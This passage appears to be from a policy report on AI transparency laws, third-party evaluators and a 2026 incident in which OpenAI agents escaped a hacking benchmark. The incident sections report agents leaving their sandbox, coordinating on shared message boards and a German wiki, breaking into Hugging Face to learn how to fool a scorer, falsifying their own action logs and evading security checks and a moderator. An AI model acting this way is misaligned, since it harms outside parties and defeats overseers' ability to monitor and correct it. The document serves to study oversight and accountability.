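The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or court ruling appears to have followed. The public doesn't know whether officials examined the evidence and found no breach, are still investigating, or never looked.

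In September the Midas Project made another accusation, which outsiders can check more easily. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. In it, the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to Forlini, the system cards for its next three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. They used the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations.

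That reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results of assessments done under the framework. Anyone who reads the framework and the three system cards can see that the tiers are missing. Compulsory publication gave a small nonprofit enough evidence to make a serious accusation, but the nonprofit still needs the Attorney General to act on it.

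### The case for starting with transparency

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that had written a test for dangerous hacking skill into law in early 2025 might have chosen one that every leading model now passes. If the law instead requires each developer to set and publish its own thresholds, the developer can update them without waiting for the legislature.

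Singer, Ziosi and colleagues base their case on what they call the evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Disclosure produces some of the missing evidence in the meantime. They don't think SB 53 is enough, and they want California to make sure it hears about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. Their views deserve attention but aren't neutral. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report. One of the other writers has since joined Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California study, now works at Anthropic.

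The main objection to these laws, that officials can't tell whether companies comply, doesn't apply to every duty. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, whether a system card arrived on release day, and whether the card includes the promised risk tiers. But an official needs OpenAI's internal test results to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the unredacted text to judge whether a redaction was necessary. Compliance is hardest to check on the most dangerous subjects, because companies have the best reasons to keep those secret.

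This also weakens the argument from the evidence dilemma. Disclosure can't guide later laws very well if nobody knows which disclosures are accurate, and companies might reassure legislators just by testing less or writing vaguely. Bailey and the Carnegie paper are probably right that California couldn't have written good technical rules in 2025. But that is a reason not to fix safety thresholds in law, not a reason to keep an independent person from reading the evidence. An auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises without the state deciding what those promises should be. The shortage of auditors was a better reason for delay, but the 2030 start date had already allowed for it.

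In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It requested that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

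## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and what was disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the copies of the models separate and offline, but hundreds of them, without being told to, got onto the internet, cooperated with each other and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how to cheat on the test.

US state laws probably didn't require OpenAI to report anything, but it disclosed much of this voluntarily and let outside investigators study part of it. The incident is a rare chance to compare voluntary disclosure, outside investigation and mandatory reporting for the same events.

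### Who knew what, and when

The trouble started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent (a copy of a model that carries out a task using software tools) couldn't find a file it needed during training. It left a note for other agents in a system they all shared. Others found the note and added their own, turning the system into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the system to reach the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed both problems. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

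OpenAI had two more warnings before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and saw that agents were using the shared system as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded and crashed the system, responders discovered that the agents had also gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the system down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Other staff had known about the message board for weeks, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 response didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

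The agents set up a new message board on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face stopped them. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

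On July 19, another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were taking over part of the company's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

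OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21, a day after making the connection. That was fast, but its first account was incomplete. In this record of what became public, bold marks information that came first from someone other than OpenAI:

| Date | New information | Who made it public | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | **Hugging Face** | First public account |
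| July 21 | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI | Hugging Face hadn't known who the attacker was |
| July 28 | The unreleased model was a research prototype; agents had used accounts on four other services | OpenAI | OpenAI had called the model "pre-release" and hadn't mentioned the accounts |
| August 5 | Agents had used message boards since May and had taken over part of OpenAI's own network by July 19 | OpenAI | The July statements mentioned neither |
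| By August 26 | Staff had noticed problems in May and let a test continue after an alarm in June | OpenAI | The July statements mentioned no earlier warnings |
| August 26 | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | **METR and Redwood Research** | OpenAI had written that they wanted the solutions |
| September 4 | Agents had also used a German website as a message board | **Outside researchers** | OpenAI hadn't disclosed it |

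Part of OpenAI's first statement was accurate but misleading. The company wrote on July 21 that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover agents in OpenAI's network, but it did so six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and it needed Hugging Face's help to connect the agents to the attack.

The agents' motive also turned out to be different. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of them had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They believed that the scorer would check how they had got those answers, so they attacked Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the attack didn't improve their scores. Readers of the July statement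 would have worried about models that steal answers, but models that put this much effort into deceiving their graders are arguably a bigger problem, because developers rely on grades to decide whether a model is safe.

OpenAI was under pressure to publish more. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had helped with Hugging Face's account, but it was still odd that the victim published most of the detail. OpenAI first disclosed the message board on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Three weeks later it published 37 pages of its own, on the same day as 91 pages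 from METR and Redwood (Fortune, 2026).

The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends the changes, arguing that a company fails its readers only if it alters its claims silently. OpenAI did date its updates, and nobody could have expected a complete account within a day. But that defence doesn't cover what OpenAI left out. By July 21 it knew that agents had taken over part of its own network, and it didn't mention this for another two weeks. It may have wanted to finish repairing the network first, though it hasn't given that as a reason.

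By August 26 OpenAI was much franker. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in its blog post the same day that they "should have".

### Whether the law required a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories, and the attack on Hugging Face clearly falls outside three of them:

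| Critical safety incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because this takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
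| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Possibly, if it met two further conditions |

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the attack arguably met the condition about evaluations, since ExploitGym tests hacking in a controlled setting and nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

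METR later supplied evidence that they had. At least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. The agents also tried to get around OpenAI's automated security checks, which surely count as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", even if a lawyer could argue that a scorer doesn't.

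Arnold and Llerena thought catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy, because an attack that injured nobody and cost relatively little falls far short of mass casualties. That judgment also looks less clear since August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' abilities now present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The company would find it awkward to argue that the incident didn't demonstrate an increase in risk.

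Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Most of this evidence was not yet public, and METR and OpenAI published their reports sixteen days later. Unless OpenAI had already shared the details privately, Snow had to judge whether the agents were deceptive without the best evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

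Arnold and Llerena identify this basic flaw. Officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but the developer has to report only if both are true. Even then, the report to the state needs to include little more than a date and a short summary.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were much better than that. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public couldn't answer, including how OpenAI had detected the activity, what instructions the agents had received and whether there had been similar incidents before. By the end of August, OpenAI and METR had answered most of the factual questions. OpenAI was also quicker than the law would have required. It linked its models to the attack on July 20, so under SB 53 it would have had until August 4 to send Cal OES a confidential report.

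Mandatory reporting could have been more useful before the attack. If the law had covered agents that reach the internet against their developer's instructions, a report on what the OpenAI team saw around May 26 would have been due by about June 10, a month before the break-in. If the 15-day period had started with the June 27 alarm, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack, which suggests that 15 days is too long for some warnings. An official in Sacramento might not have understood the report or had the power to stop the tests. But someone senior at OpenAI would presumably have had to read it before the company sent it, and might have learned about the message board.

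Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been harmed. To limit the burden, they suggest letting companies send a brief notice first and the details once the emergency is over. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the rules. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but Wiener wasn't neutral, since they were defending their own bill and running for Congress at the time.

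### Six days inside OpenAI

Two researchers from METR, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Cotra and Greenblatt have urged developers to publish more evidence about risk. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

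OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own network on July 19. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had worked together or concealed what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

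The investigators' most impressive work was checking whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, that logged individual agents' reasoning and actions. They took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

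OpenAI then shared a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a particular agent. They learned only after receiving the larger set that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records. Readers of a published report could not have done this, because they would have lacked the messages and transcripts and had no way to tell that 70% of the activity was missing.

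About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join or limited what they did. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

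The investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have lied. The investigators couldn't run their own experiments on the other model, which powered about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

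OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. That statement is useful, but readers have to trust METR that it is accurate. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

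In a footnote, METR says it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. It admits these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

Critics thought the terms were much too restrictive. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, blamed the arrangement more than the investigators, because OpenAI alone decides what access METR gets. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed. Nathan Calvin of Encode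 told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

METR defends the arrangement, saying it worked. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, answered their questions, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way. METR calls this an "excellent precedent". One of the investigators was also free to call the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

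Wildeford's comparison is a little unfair, since the investigators ended up with over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. The complaint about scope is much stronger. The most important question about OpenAI's conduct is why three sets of warnings didn't stop the tests, but the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's response. They also fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder reported that METR had argued in late July that such investigations should explain both what motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives, but this one covered only the motives. In the footnote, the investigators largely concede Krueger's point. That is admirably honest, but an investigator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have needed to write it.

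### The German wiki

Nine days after the two reports came out, Reuters revealed another incident. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two outside researchers who said they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The agents had been using the site since May to swap ways of cheating on tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

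The researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had no access to OpenAI and found the edits in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The evidence pointing to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to the company, and the site's logs appeared to show visits by OpenAI employees. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story came out.

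Two of Reuters's sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It told Seetharaman and Satter that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. According to Nolan, OpenAI later added that the incident resembled others it had disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

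This defence has some merit. Writing on a wiki that anyone can edit is much less serious than breaking into a company, and OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents used unauthorised message boards during training. But the wiki showed that agents had been using a public website this way for about two months and had tried to evade a human moderator. Knowing this would have made it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as the result of one unusual hacking test. METR's report had included a hint from several OpenAI researchers, who told the investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. But the investigators had agreed not to ask whether there was a wider pattern.

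TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances. Around the time of the Reuters story, for example, the company disclosed that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight. The argument fits how OpenAI handled the wiki, but not its detailed report on Hugging Face. The article goes too far in claiming that automated detection had never caught such agents, because monitoring tools raised the alarms at OpenAI in June and July. OpenAI's bigger problem was how people responded to them.

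The wiki also led to the only publicly known report under a mandatory scheme. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when, according to Nolan. European officials may have known before Reuters did. If so, mandatory reporting informed a regulator, but the public still found out only through two people using a search engine.

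### How the four tasks got done

Outsiders found out several things that OpenAI hadn't volunteered, but they relied on very different kinds of access. Hugging Face examined its own servers, Von Arx and Byrd used a public website, and METR had OpenAI's transcripts. No outsider could have discovered what the agents were doing inside OpenAI in May, because it left no publicly visible trace.

Many of OpenAI's claims remain unchecked. OpenAI wrote that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider could test this by running the system on the transcripts, but METR had agreed not to assess safeguards. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor for the investigation, but doesn't make clear whether the current system includes those improvements.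 If it does, the result is less impressive, because OpenAI had tuned the system to recognise that behaviour. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI alone decided how much risk to accept. Its staff chose to let the test continue in June and to resume testing on July 7, although Hugging Face bore much of the harm. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training, and as of August 26 it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards models for success. It also made a rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI can reverse any of them without outside approval.

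No one compelled OpenAI to change, either. The company is writing a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that expanding the existing laws to cover every company would be a more durable solution. OpenAI's August request to strengthen SB 53 is partly in line with this view, but a call to "expand safeguards" doesn't specify which incidents a developer would have to report. An amendment that covered only break-ins at other companies would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, but not to the warnings in May and June that might have prevented it. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, which could cover the questions that OpenAI excluded from METR's.

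## Outside evaluators who work by invitation

METR could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. By late 2026, several evaluators were working with leading developers on similar terms, some for months at a time. Any invited evaluator risks just repeating the company's account under a more trusted name.

Suppose Kestrel's developer asks a nonprofit to check its claim that the guarded model can exploit only 8 of 200 known flaws. The developer gives the nonprofit access to the guarded version for three days, chooses the flaws to test, pays a fee that it can cancel, and approves the report before publication. The nonprofit will probably confirm the figure, and readers will learn little that they couldn't have learned by buying Kestrel themselves.

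The developer could improve any of these terms a little or a lot. It could give the evaluator access to the unguarded version its engineers use, and could add the logs of its own tests or its records of how staff responded to alarms. It could also let the evaluator choose the flaws or ask a different question, such as who has been using the unguarded model and for what.

Evaluators also need enough time to elicit a model's full capabilities, or their results may make it look safer than it is. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but METR complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

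An evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on its findings. A fee paid in advance is better than one the developer can cancel, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Funding that the developer doesn't control is better still, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that it makes auditors more truthful. The developer's control over publication can also vary, from approving every word to removing only genuine secrets. An evaluator with full access but no right to publish may help the company a great deal, but it can't tell the public what it found.

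### One company's risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up work on weapons or more dangerous AI. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

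METR began its official review on March 6. Unlike the public, it saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Anthropic also gave METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

The survey questions were a serious weakness. The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then truthfully have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is hardly a very low risk.

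Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

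METR also thought the survey tested for the wrong thing. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could fully automate research, but progress could become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction and AI did all the experiments and analysis.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed in the end because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. A reader of the risk report could have criticised the small sample, but not the wording of questions that Anthropic hadn't published.

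The review led to a modest correction. On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the changes METR expected. METR dropped two criticisms from the second review, including the one about the missing answer. The flaws in the survey's design remained, and METR recommended that future surveys have more participants, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

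Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from it. METR was free to tell people that the review was under way, which would have made a veto awkward. The review came out on May 8, nine weeks after it began. It didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information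 METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response.

The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The agents had considerable means. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that, where progress was easy to verify, they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.

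The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this reassurance to weaken within months.

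That forecast now looks accurate. OpenAI's agents left their first note on a shared message board on May 12, a week before the report came out, and attacked Hugging Face in July. The same events show the limits of an assessment that covers a fixed period. METR's assessment window had closed on March 16, and it planned its next one for late 2026, so nobody from METR was there to ask about the message board when staff noticed it in May.

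Any of the companies could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. If the company with the most alarming evidence had withdrawn, the industry would have looked safer than it was.

METR also admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with its main findings. METR lists these omissions among the effects of needing good relationships with the companies, though most careful authors would have made them anyway. Comparisons between the companies would have been very useful to a buyer choosing between two models or an official deciding which company to inspect first.

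### Working inside the company

Testing only the finished model is even less informative. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, for example on whether it monitors every use of a model.

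An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host such evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

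| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Set separately for each assessment |
| Veto | None | Transluce controls its own report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published a major assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask for one |
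| How long it lasts | Amodei promised "ongoing" access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

Anthropic's lack of a veto, which Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, is a real change from the spring. Anthropic still kept the power to require some redactions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) described this power as applying to certain sensitive findings, but for the assessment that METR published on November 5, it covered any non-public information.

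OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

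The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. If Transluce worked on these terms at Kestrel's developer, it could examine the unguarded version engineers use, but could publish findings only about the version on sale, which outsiders can already test. Its unredacted findings would still go to a safety committee of the board. OpenAI has such a committee, and Transluce can complain to it directly about access or redactions. This is better than reporting only to the staff who built the model, but the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it isn't an outside body.

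Apollo's team of six can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody monitored a model for a month. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are missing, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also means that employees, who are the most candid source of information, are the hardest source for Apollo to use.

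Apollo Research did win some valuable terms. According to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) also emphasises Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Transluce does, but only within a narrow area. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to external oversight.

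Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since no one forced OpenAI to run them, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He seems right about access, but it is less clear that Anthropic's arrangement is more secure. Both companies acted voluntarily, and an "ongoing" promise may be no harder to end than a four-month contract. The main protection is publicity. A company could have withdrawn from the Frontier Risk Report unnoticed, but many people would notice if Anthropic removed METR's six people.

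Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is probably too large to depend on this contract, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and alarming findings could hurt that business.

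### What a redaction summary protects

An evaluator that lets a company remove evidence from a report can at least tell readers how much the removals matter. METR does this with a redaction summary statement, a short notice at the top of the report. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. An accountant's opinion on a company's books similarly tells readers whether the accountant had serious reservations, without showing them every receipt.

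The November 5 statement was much less reassuring. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

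Anthropic's reason is a good one if faster AI development is itself dangerous, though keeping secrets from competitors also benefits its business. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to weigh it as a whole. Other scientists could have helped with this, as Cotra had argued six weeks earlier, but readers of the assessment mostly have to accept METR's judgement.

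The evaluators learned something that Anthropic's public report had left out. The August report described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic added that a speed-up above two seemed "plausible", although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts this and reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

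Nothing in the public version was false, but Anthropic had made its position sound more certain than it was. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have made that argument with any confidence.

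A redaction summary protects readers only from removals that the evaluator knows about and considers important. Evaluators have to judge what is important, and METR admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details from the Frontier Risk Report without a specific note. More seriously, the summary can't cover evidence that the company never handed over. When METR began investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first set of transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR could have truthfully written in a redaction summary that week that OpenAI had removed nothing important.

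The statement also doesn't help if the company can block the whole report. In the spring, METR could have disclosed any redactions Anthropic made to its review, but Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, including that disclosure.

### Grading the audit

These arrangements would be easier to compare if evaluators described them in a standard way. In a paper on frontier AI auditing from the research institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4 is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

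The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, so a company could pass an AAL-1 audit and still have dangerous problems that only a deeper audit would find. METR's review of the February report would presumably rank low because METR relied on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five employees and would have had little chance of noticing if they were false. An embedded team that can read the messages and talk to the employees has a much better chance of noticing. But even that team needs some way to learn about records nobody has shown it, which is why the highest level is so demanding.

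The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets out the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot with OpenAI. If most respected evaluators insisted on the same minimum, a developer would have more trouble finding one that accepts weaker terms. It could still hire a firm that ignores the standard, unless customers or insurers rejected that firm's reports or the law did not recognize them.

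Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo's team will do this at OpenAI with claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". The paper warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

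### The price of goodwill

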